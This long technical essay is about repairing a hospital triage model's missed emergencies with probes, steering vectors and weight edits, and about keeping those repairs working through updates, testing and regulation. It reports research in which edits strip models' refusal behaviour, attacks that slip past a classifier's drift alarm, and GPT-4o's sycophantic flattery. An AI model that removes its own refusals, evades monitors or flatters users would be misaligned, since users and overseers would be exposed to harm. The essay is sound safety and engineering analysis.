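Several other studies have found information in a model's activations that its answers don't reflect. The results depend heavily on which tokens the probe reads. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 60 triage cases. Probes on the patient's description detected emergencies with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. At the token where the model picks a multiple-choice answer, the AUROC was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, close to guessing, but still 0.87 for the smallest model. In Qwen3-8B, the information may therefore be hard to find by the time the model answers. A probe that averages over the whole message, like the one by Basu and colleagues, can't detect such a loss.

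A direction that detects a property perfectly can also push the answer the wrong way. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and events. A probe told invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along the difference of means made the model invent more answers. The researchers then built two other directions from the model's output matrix, one for detecting invented names and one for refusing. These had a cosine of only 0.12, so they rotated the first by 15° towards the second:

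$$d = \cos 15^\circ\, d_{\text{detect}} + \sin 15^\circ\, d_{\perp}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to $d_{\text{detect}}$, scaled to length 1. On new questions, steering along $d$ raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. It caused one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real things. This test is better designed than the triage study, with new cases, a count of false alarms and 100 random directions as controls. It doesn't show that the rotation helped, because it didn't try the unrotated direction on the new questions, and that direction had done almost as well in a small trial.

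Liu's experiment is closest to the hospital's problem. Liu used 1,273 medical exam questions and tried to correct errors on questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right. None of 29 steering settings, some of which used the probe's own direction, reliably improved accuracy. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed it by less than one point. In three settings that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers but had no overall benefit. The signal was weak to begin with, since the probe identified this kind of error with 71.6% accuracy, and always guessing the more common kind would have scored 66.7%.

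Two other approaches did better. A small trained network that adjusted the activations corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 2.8 points. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers gained 7.4 points. This took ten times as much computation but didn't require access to activations. The hospital's messages are short, so labeling each one several times would be practical.

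The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied four models that could call a calculator or a search engine. Probes could often detect when a model needed the tool, and in most cases where the model made the wrong decision, the probe was right.

These experiments all used models with at most 12 billion weights. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured a related gap in cancer care for frontier models, using only their written answers. In 3.1–9.1% of items, a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but didn't choose it. Even these figures may overstate the gap, because a model can mention a step without judging it correct.

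### Sending the flagged cases to a nurse

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends cases to a person. On their data, this would work much better than steering. At its best layer, the probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly. It made 15 errors, so it missed at most 15 hazards, compared with 64 after the strongest steering. A nurse would have to read between 129 and 159 cases, or fewer if the software skipped those the model had already flagged.

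Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging work on models' internals by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. By that standard, a probe that gets the right messages to a nurse is useful even if nobody can use it to steer the model. The triage study's title, *Interpretability without actionability*, is too pessimistic in this respect.

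The evidence for using the probe on real messages is still thin. Only 12 of the real messages contained hazards, and the probe could have missed all 12 and still been 94% accurate overall. Even if it caught all 12, its true miss rate could be as high as 22%. At the same 6% hazard rate, doctors would need to label about 1,700 messages to test the probe on 100 real hazards.

Liu's results are another reason to run such a test. A probe that predicted whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out training data but only 0.610 on the exam's test questions. Answering only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores still raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, writing about a related type of detector, say that a clinical monitor needs a trial on new patients before anyone relies on it.

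The hospital should test a word-counting classifier and the model's own probability estimates on the same labelled messages. If either catches as many hazards as the probe with the same number of alarms, the nurse can get the same help without anyone reading the model's activations.

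## Keeping a patch working when the model or its use changes

The hospital tests a patch on one model file, stored at one precision, with one system prompt and messages from its current patients. All of these can change later, even though the hospital won't retrain its model. The developer may release a new version, a supplier may fine-tune the patched file for other clinics, or the IT department may compress it to fit a cheaper processor. The table shows roughly what each change could break.

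| Change | Monitor on text | Probe | Steering | Rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Little, unless answers change | The direction can move | The direction can move | Training can overwrite or bypass it |
| New model version | Little, unless answers change | Needs retesting, often rebuilding | Needs retesting, often rebuilding | Missing from the new file |
| Lower precision | Little | Little | Little, but the model itself may get worse | Rounding can erase it |
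| New system prompt | Little, unless answers change | Activations shift | The gain can shrink | The new answer may not carry over |
| New users | Threshold may be wrong | Threshold may be wrong | Vector or strength may not suit them | New phrasings may miss it |
| New languages | Often untested | Often untested | Direction and threshold can differ | Often fails to transfer |

Changes to the model affect a text monitor least because it is separate software. Probes and steering vectors depend on directions in one model's activations, and an edit is part of that model's weights.

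### Fine-tuning a model with steering in its weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five chat models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and then fine-tuned all the weights. One edit removed or weakened the refusal direction, using the arithmetic described earlier, and the other amplified a direction for brief answers.

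The further training was ordinary and was not designed to undo the edits. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from a general set of example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, and a second model scored them, giving harmful answers low scores. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused and the average length of its brief answers in tokens.

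| Model | Refusals: original, edited | After supervised | After reinforcement | Length: original, edited | After supervised | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97%, 8% | 63% | 8% | 82, 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96%, 1% | 51% | 1% | 170, 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98%, 4% | 45% | 3% | 130, 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99%, 12% | 86% | 14% | 31, 17 | 27 | 15 |
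| SOLAR-10.7B | 60%, 4% | 62% | 10% | 127, 72 | 128 | 75 |

The share of the effect that survives is

$$\frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lost (96 − 51)/(96 − 1), or 47%, of its effect after supervised fine-tuning. On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning, while the brevity edit lost 27% under supervised fine-tuning and nothing under reinforcement learning.

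The two setups used different data and settings, so reinforcement learning may not preserve edits better in general. Glass and colleagues think the edits faded where the training opposed them. The training data included example refusals, which directly oppose the refusal edit, but little that opposed brevity. This explanation fits the averages, but SOLAR lost the whole brevity effect on the same data, and the researchers did not test the explanation by varying the share of refusals.

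Whether an edit appears to survive fine-tuning also depends on the comparison. After the same fine-tuning, the edited SOLAR refused 62% of the requests and an unedited SOLAR refused 79%, so the refusal edit still had some effect. Comparing the edited, fine-tuned model only with the original would hide this effect, because the two refused equally often.

Fine-tuning restored a behaviour these models originally had. The main uncertainty for the hospital is whether a patch that adds a new behaviour would last for a longer or shorter time.

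### Why the weights can't show that a patch still works

Training could have restored the refusals by reversing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues computed

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{trained}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the edited direction and $\lVert d^\top W\rVert$ measures how strongly a matrix writes along it. A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the original strength is back. The average was 0.004, or 0.4%, and no run reached 2%, even when the behaviour had returned completely. Across the 20 runs, $\rho$ had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour came back.

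Fine-tuning can restore refusals that an edit removed, even if the edited matrix stays the same. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1), where the first number is the component along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if a later layer's score is above 1. The score is the dot product of the activation and that layer's weights, (1, 0), so it is 2 and the model refuses. The edit sets the first number to 0, which leaves (0, 1) and a score of 0, so the model complies. If fine-tuning then changes the later layer's weights to (1, 1.5), the score becomes 1.5 and the model refuses again.

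Glass and colleagues did not trace how their models recovered. The training changes were 2.9 times as large along the edited direction as along random ones, so the models may also have learned a new, weak way of writing along it. Either way, an operator who inspected the weights would find the edit almost unchanged and could wrongly conclude that it still worked. Only running the model on test cases can show whether it does. Where the serving software allows it, Glass and colleagues prefer steering the model as it runs, because the operator can recompute the vector after any training. To do that, the hospital needs to keep the texts it used to build the vector.

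### Edited facts and probes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also erase edited facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. In the worst case with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices rather than all the weights, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2-7B fell from 93% to 50%. Training all the weights instead lowered it to 24%. GPT-J kept nearly all of its edits in the same test with full training, so the damage varies greatly between models.

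Fine-tuning generally erased AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes into directions that ordinary text doesn't use, which fine-tuning can change without affecting its own results. Erasing an edit doesn't always restore the old answer. In one case, the original model answered "Paris", the edited model "Philadelphia" and the fine-tuned model "London", so a test that checked only for the old answer would have missed that the edit was gone.

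Studies disagree on whether freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning protects the edits. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that it helps. Cheng and colleagues found that edit success still fell from 100% to 60%, and they conclude that freezing them is worse than training every layer. That conclusion is doubtful because their paper gives two very different results, 91% and 49–57%, for what seems to be the same test with all layers trained.

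Probes can fail without any change in the model's visible behaviour. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, then tested the frozen probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, in 54% when the model was also compressed to 4 bits, and in 2% after compression alone. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for requests that a model should refuse were the least.

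AUROC understates how much updates degrade a probe. Across all updates, the typical high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The information was usually still there, since new probes trained on the updated model recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC in the typical case. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same messages through both models, fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h$ to the old one, and gives the old probe $Ah$ instead of $h$. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. The hospital can use this method only if it has kept the old model.

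Tsatsos (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Probes for harmful requests kept nearly the same AUROC when moved from four base models to chat and reasoning models trained from them, even though the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Those probes used XSTest, as did Duan's most stable probes, which might explain why the results agree. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 8–10 AUROC points on XSTest after a small model's refusal training, so XSTest can't be the whole explanation.

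Keeping the old threshold can produce more false positives on a new model, even if AUROC is stable. The base-model probes flagged 29–42% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38–68% on the reasoning models at the same threshold.

### Compressing the model

Operators often *quantise* a model, storing each weight in fewer bits, and steering seems to tolerate this well. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, recomputed steering vectors at each precision for models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989–0.998 with the 16-bit vectors, and the 4-bit vectors had similarities of 0.945–0.990. Operators may not need to recompute the vectors. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, steered two small models away from toxic text and found that steering computed at full precision did not work significantly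 worse on the 4-bit versions than steering recomputed for them.

The underlying model may change more than the patch does. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, compression to 4 bits lowered unsteered Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 54.5% to 36.5%. Compression to 4 bits also made one of Makarov's unsteered models clearly more toxic. An operator who tested only the patched model could blame the patch for these changes.

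Rank-one edits are more vulnerable to compression because they consist of many small changes. *CACHE-UK* (2026) explains that rounding can erase these changes. If the weights in a matrix span a range of 0.3, 4 bits allow 16 values in steps of 0.02, and 8 bits allow steps of about 0.001. Adding 0.005 to a weight of 0.04 stored in 4 bits gives 0.045, which rounds back to 0.04. If the operator edits before compressing, the original weights lie anywhere between the steps, so about a quarter of them round to a different value than they would have without the edit, and the edit moves those weights by 0.02 instead of 0.005. The edit then survives on average but becomes noisy. Keeping the edited matrix at higher precision avoids both problems.

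*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that compressing a model after editing damaged the edits, most steeply between 4 and 2 bits. Compressing before editing generally worked better, but the best order depended on the compression method. Testing only the edited prompts may not reveal the weakness. In the *CACHE-UK* tests at 4 bits, existing editing methods almost always worked on those prompts but worked on only 12–22% of rephrasings.

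Changes to the serving software matter mainly for monitors that read the model's answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the numerical precision or the number of requests processed together moved the accuracy of probes on the prompt by at most 0.47 percentage points. The accuracy of probes on generated tokens moved by up to 2.35 points, because tiny numerical differences led the model to write different text. The hospital's probe reads patients' messages, so these changes should have little effect on it.

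### New prompts, new patients and drift alarms

The system prompt comes before the patient's message, so it can affect the activations at every later token. That may be why steering lost more than half of its gain in some of Ding and colleagues' tests when the prompt assigned a role. The fault can also depend on the prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* found that some unwanted behaviours were rarer with Anthropic's system prompts. A measured fault rate therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test, and a shorter prompt might bring an old fault back.

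A threshold can work much less well when new users send different kinds of prompts. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another collection. Prompts from ordinary use don't come with correct labels, so nobody would notice such a drop immediately.

A *drift alarm* tries to warn the operator by watching the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set, using

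$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.3. The alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds a threshold chosen from harmless traffic.

In 800 test runs with four safety classifiers, a stream of harmless prompts switched abruptly to mostly harmful ones. The alarm succeeded in 86.8% of runs, meaning that it went off only after the switch and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With the shorter window, it detected the change about 40 prompts after the switch on average. Every changed stream eventually triggered the alarm, so all the failures were false alarms. Real changes are usually more gradual, and in a simulation the alarm was reliable only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed.

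Ordinary variety in traffic also sets off drift alarms. When Leong gave one classifier a harmless mixture of chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The hospital should therefore calibrate any drift alarm on its own messages, including those from weekends and the flu season.

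The more serious limitation is that the alarm detects changes in scores, not loss of accuracy. A flu outbreak could raise the scores without making the probe less accurate. Accuracy can also fall with hardly any change in the scores. If 1,000 messages include six emergencies from a new group of patients, and the probe scores all six as routine, those six can change $D$ by at most 0.006. Leong found a similar problem with 22 attacks designed to fool one of the classifiers. Most received scores like those of harmless prompts, and the alarm missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs.

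### New languages

Lu and colleagues used English text to compute the Assistant Axis and the floor for capping, which raises activations that fall too low along the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the calculation in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity between the English axis and the other 30 ranged from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish). Axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, so most of the difference between languages is not noise.

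The English floor did not transfer to the 30 other languages, because the model's average activation in its normal character was above the floor in English but below it in all of the others. Capping would therefore alter many ordinary answers in those languages, and it would move the activations furthest in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect the answers.

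The direction transferred better across languages. In nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one made a significant difference at only one steering strength, where it did better by 1.8 percentage points. An operator with limited time should probably set a new threshold for each language before computing a new direction. All the prompts were machine-translated and no person checked them, so the results are somewhat less certain for the rarer languages.

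An edit made in one language often doesn't carry over to others. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that edits in Chinese and English change the model in almost perpendicular directions. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes two ways for transfer to fail, and both have a counterpart in ROME's formula. The key for the translated name may overlap too little with the edited key, so that $g(k')$ is close to zero. Or the keys may overlap enough, but the edit adds $v - Wk$, which was computed for English and may point the wrong way in the other language. The second problem persisted at every layer tested. If the hospital edits its emergency number, it should test the edit in every language its patients use and probably make a separate edit for each.

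Text monitors need the same tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a safety classifier can score well in English and much worse in other languages because nobody has tested its decision boundary in them.

### A maintenance routine

The hospital should give every patch a version number and record everything its test results depend on: the model file, its precision, the serving software, the system prompt and the languages tested. The record should also include the patch, with any vectors, thresholds and edited facts, and the data used to build it. Changing any of these creates a new version. Staff should keep the previous version and the unpatched model so they can undo a change or realign a probe.

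The five test sets from the original repair can serve as a *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases that staff rerun after every change. They should run it with and without the patch, because an update may have damaged the model itself. They should also compare the answers from before and after the update case by case. Suppose an update breaks eight cases and fixes two. If each changed case were equally likely to be a breakage or a fix, at least eight of the ten would be breakages 5.5% of the time, so the net loss of six could be chance. Staff should still examine the eight broken cases. As with the original repair, staff who tune the patch on the suite need new cases for the final test.

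Fine-tuning, a new model version or a new system prompt should trigger the full test suite and a new choice of threshold. After compression, a short check may be enough for a probe, as Duan suggests, but an edit needs to be tested again on all its rephrasings. Before a new clinic or language group starts using the system, doctors should label some of that group's messages. A drift alarm is a reason to label a sample of recent messages, because only those labels can show whether accuracy has fallen.

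Some failures will not trigger a warning, so staff also need to check a regular sample of messages that the probe did not flag. With the earlier figures, the probe misses six emergencies in every 1,000 messages, so a sample of 300 unflagged messages would contain about two. If the probe got worse and caught only half of the emergencies, the same sample would contain about nine. Checking 300 messages at two minutes each takes ten hours, which a hospital could manage every few months.

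Finally, each version needs an expiry date. The studies measure the damage from particular changes, not from the passage of time, so they can't be used to set it. Six months would be a reasonable start for a clinic whose patients and software change slowly. On that date, a named person should repeat the full tests on newly labelled messages and either renew or retire the patch. Until they do, nurses should read every message, because switching the patch off would bring back the original fault.

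## Deciding whether a patch is enough for a safety-critical fault

A patch can pass the hospital's whole regression suite and still miss some emergencies, so the hospital has to decide how many misses it can tolerate. Suppose it receives 50,000 messages a year, 6% of them emergencies, and its doctors estimate that one missed emergency in 20 ends in death or lasting injury. If the hospital will accept at most one such outcome a year, the miss rate $m$ has to satisfy

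$$50{,}000 \times 0.06 \times m \times \frac{1}{20} \le 1$$

so $m$ can be at most 1/150, or about 0.7%. The probe in the earlier examples missed 10% of emergencies, which would mean 15 deaths or lasting injuries a year. A patch can therefore be a big improvement on the unpatched model and still be unacceptable. Nurses who read every message miss some emergencies too, and if the hospital measured how many, it could use that rate as its limit instead.

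Other faults need different limits. It's acceptable for a prompt that tells a model not to mention goblins to fail one time in ten, because nobody gets hurt. A wrong number for the emergency line could kill someone, but software can compare every phone number in an answer with the right one, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on a sample. Missed emergencies are harder to guard against because the harm is severe and the only sure way to check a label is for someone to read the message.

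The hospital should write down its limit before the final test, because people who have spent weeks on a patch will be tempted to accept whatever rate it achieves.

### What a clean test can establish

As in the earlier calculation for a probe's threshold, a patch that fails on a share $p$ of emergencies has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of handling $n$ independent ones without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

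$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So 300 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 1%, and 30,000 support 1 in 10,000.

Only emergencies count as trials. When 6% of messages are emergencies, doctors would have to label about 5,000 real messages to find 300 emergencies, and 500,000 to find 30,000. At two minutes per message, the larger test would take one doctor about nine years of full-time work.

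The hospital's limit is 1/150, so it needs to test the patch on about 450 emergencies with no misses. A test this strict will often reject a good patch, so the hospital may prefer a larger test that allows one or two misses. The last column gives the chance that a patch with a true miss rate of only 0.1% passes.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Real messages to label | Chance that the good patch passes |
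|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 7,500 | 64% |
| 1 | 710 | 11,800 | 84% |
| 2 | 940 | 15,700 | 93% |

Staff have to choose a row before testing. If they test 450 emergencies, find one miss and then test another 260, the patch gets two chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. If staff write 30 versions of each of ten emergencies, and the patch tends to catch all versions of an emergency or none, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300. Ten trials without a miss only support the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

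An overall rate can also hide a dangerous gap in one category. Basu and colleagues used vignettes from 18 clinical categories, and supporting a 1% limit in every category would take 5,400 emergencies, or 300 for each. If one emergency in 100 is a severe allergic reaction, the hospital sees 30 a year and would need ten years to collect 300. Invented cases can make up some of the shortfall, but they may be easier than real ones.

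Even a large number of clean trials provides little evidence about inputs unlike those in the test. Suppose 5% of next year's emergencies come from a new clinic whose patients write differently, and the patch misses 40% of them. That group alone adds two percentage points to the miss rate, three times the hospital's limit. The bound gives even less assurance for faults that people exploit on purpose, such as help with weapons, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works and can then reuse it.

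### Layers that fail together

An operator who can't get one patch below the limit may add another. If two layers each miss 10% of emergencies and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, if they miss shares $a$ and $b$, the chance that both miss is

$$ab + \phi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between their misses. With two 10% layers this is $0.01 + 0.09\phi$, so a correlation of just 0.1 raises the combined rate from 1% to 1.9%.

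Errors are likely to be correlated because some emergencies are hard for any detector. Suppose 5% of emergencies are described so vaguely that each layer misses 90% of them, and each misses 5.8% of the rest. Each layer still misses about 10% overall, but together they miss

$$0.05 \times 0.9^2 + 0.95 \times 0.058^2 \approx 4.4\%$$

A third layer of the same kind would only lower this to about 3.7%, although multiplying the three rates would give 0.1%.

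A system can have fewer independent layers of protection than it appears to. If the hospital steers only the messages that its probe flags, an emergency that the probe misses gets neither an alarm nor a correction. A nurse who reads only flagged messages can remove false alarms but can't find the emergencies that the probe missed. The hospital can catch more of them by combining detectors that make different mistakes, as Anthropic did with its probe and classifier. It should then run the whole system on the same test emergencies and count the ones that get past every layer.

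### Making failures visible

When triage labels an emergency "routine", the label looks the same as a correct one, so nobody may notice the error until the patient gets worse. The hospital can't make every wrong label visible, but it can make sure staff find out when a patch stops running.

With a monitor, the software can hold each label until the monitor's score arrives, and send the message to a nurse if none does. Steering is easier to lose without noticing, because a server that restarts without the plug-in still produces ordinary-looking labels. To catch this, the hospital could send a few test messages through the live system every hour, using messages that the model labels correctly only when steered. An edit is stored in the model file, so the software can check at every start that it has loaded the right file.

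The hospital should also have enough nurses available to read every message on the day the patch fails.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI used a patch and then a rollback on the same fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release of the faulty GPT-4o update in ChatGPT to Thursday 24 April and the following day. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI says can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, so even rare harmful answers could have reached many people.

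By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. For a day or so, the prompt change was the main protection, and OpenAI published no measurements of how well it worked.

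The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. The hospital could adopt a similar rule and let the nurses who try out a patch block it, even if it scores well.

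OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Patches could interact in the same way, so a new prompt and a new steering vector need to be tested together even if each has passed its own test.

Rolling back worked because the update had introduced the fault. The hospital's model has missed emergencies from the beginning, so no earlier version would help.

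### Alternatives to a patch

| Option | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the model's use | Some messages carry much less risk than others | Patients may put a message in the wrong group |
| Have a nurse read everything | There are enough nurses | About 1,700 hours a year |
| Switch the model off | Nurses can take over completely | Nobody sorts the queue, so urgent messages may wait |
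| Return to an earlier version | The fault came with a change | Older faults may return |
| Replace the model | A better one is available and affordable | The new model needs all the same tests |

Narrowing the model's use can achieve more than a better patch. Suppose half of the 50,000 messages are appointment and prescription requests, and only 1% of these are emergencies, compared with 11% of the rest. If nurses read all the other messages, the model handles 250 emergencies a year instead of 3,000. With the same estimate of harm, the tolerable miss rate rises from 0.7% to 8%, and a test with no misses needs fewer than 40 emergencies. Finding that many still means labelling almost 4,000 of these requests.

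Reading every message at this volume takes about one full-time nurse, and a service with a million messages a year would need about 20. The model can still be useful if it only decides which messages the nurse reads first, because an emergency it misses then waits a few hours instead of being overlooked. The nurse shouldn't see the model's label before making a judgement, since a "routine" label might make a vague emergency easier to dismiss.

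### What EU law requires

If the hospital is in the EU, its triage system is probably *high-risk* under the AI Act, since Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients. The hospital may also have the duties of the system's *provider*, even though it didn't train the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a company builds a recruiting tool on someone else's general-purpose system and becomes the provider of a high-risk system by giving it that purpose.

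Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems already in use. The provider must inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the provider learns that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate the causes immediately and notify the authorities.

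Basu and colleagues argue that the AI Act and 2025 draft guidance from the FDA assume that people who can interpret a model can also correct its errors. Article 20 of the Act doesn't depend on this assumption, because a provider that can't correct a system can disable it.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Those product laws include the law on medical devices, which may already impose separate duties.

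Most other parts of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They include Article 79, which covers AI systems that present a risk. If the authorities find that such a system breaches the Act, they must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The authorities will probably make little use of this power against high-risk systems until the postponed requirements apply. Article 82 also requires them to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

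### Whether a patch counts as the correction

Article 20 doesn't prescribe a technique, so a monitor, steering vector or edit could presumably count as the correction if it brings the system into compliance. A patch may also be the only repair an operator can finish in 15 working days.

Monitors have the clearest support in the legal texts. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Whether the ban covers a system not intended for this depends partly on the provider having adequate safeguards. The Omnibus gives filters, content classifiers and guardrails on prompts as examples, alongside measures taken in training. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The list of examples doesn't mention steering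 or weight edits, and it applies only to this ban, but it suggests that EU lawmakers are willing to accept a working monitor around a model that could still produce the banned material.

A patch may still need its own conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new one after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples, so adding a monitor or a steering plug-in might qualify even though the weights stay the same.

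Even changing a threshold might affect a system's compliance. In one example that Schnurr presents as ambiguous, a company lowers the cut-off score for shortlisting job applicants, which may change the system's risks although its code and training data stay the same. The hospital would make the same kind of change by moving its probe's threshold. It's also unclear whether a change "affects" compliance if it only improves it. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

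A new assessment may not be a great burden, because the provider carries it out without an outside body for most systems in Annex III, and much of the work would be testing that the hospital should do anyway. A system that is also a medical device has to follow the procedure for devices instead. Providers have few official standards to test against, since only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

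The hospital can reduce the work by planning for patches in its first assessment. It could specify the range of permitted thresholds, the tests a new vector must pass and the highest acceptable miss rate. Article 43's exception for changes planned in advance covers only systems that continue to learn, so it doesn't apply to a frozen model. The definition of a substantial modification should still help, because it excludes planned changes in any system.

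Planning a patch for one system may not be enough if other systems use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses this estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. A planned update to the first system makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may get worse because nobody validated them with the new estimates. If other software uses the triage labels, the hospital should retest that software after every patch.

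The Omnibus also gives some operators a reason to leave faults alone. A high-risk system already in use when the new duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A hospital that added steering in 2028 might therefore bring its whole system under the Act, which it could avoid by keeping the faulty version. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

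### Planned changes in the US

The FDA's predetermined change control plans work similarly. A plan describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer of a triage device could include new probe thresholds.

A steering vector devised to fix an unexpected fault would not be in the plan, so the usual rules for changing a device would apply. If the FDA cleared the device because it was equivalent to an existing one, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A patch meant to stop a device from missing emergencies will often be such a change.

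### Stopgaps and permanent repairs

The best argument for a patch is the harm it prevents while people work on something better. The hospital receives about 58 emergencies a week. If the unpatched model misses half of them, and a probe with a nurse checking the cases it flags reduces this to 10%, misses fall from 29 a week to about six. If one miss in 20 leads to death or lasting injury, the patch prevents about one such outcome a week. Waiting for a perfect repair would be a serious mistake if the only alternative to the patch is to keep running the faulty model.

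A patch can also be much quicker than retraining, as OpenAI's overnight prompt change was. The hospital can switch off a probe or steering vector immediately if it causes new problems, so trying one is less risky than replacing the model in a hurry.

Over ten weeks, the probe would still miss about 58 emergencies, with perhaps three serious outcomes, which is more than the hospital was willing to accept in a year. If the hospital can find a nurse to read every message for those ten weeks, it should do that and use the probe only to sort the queue.

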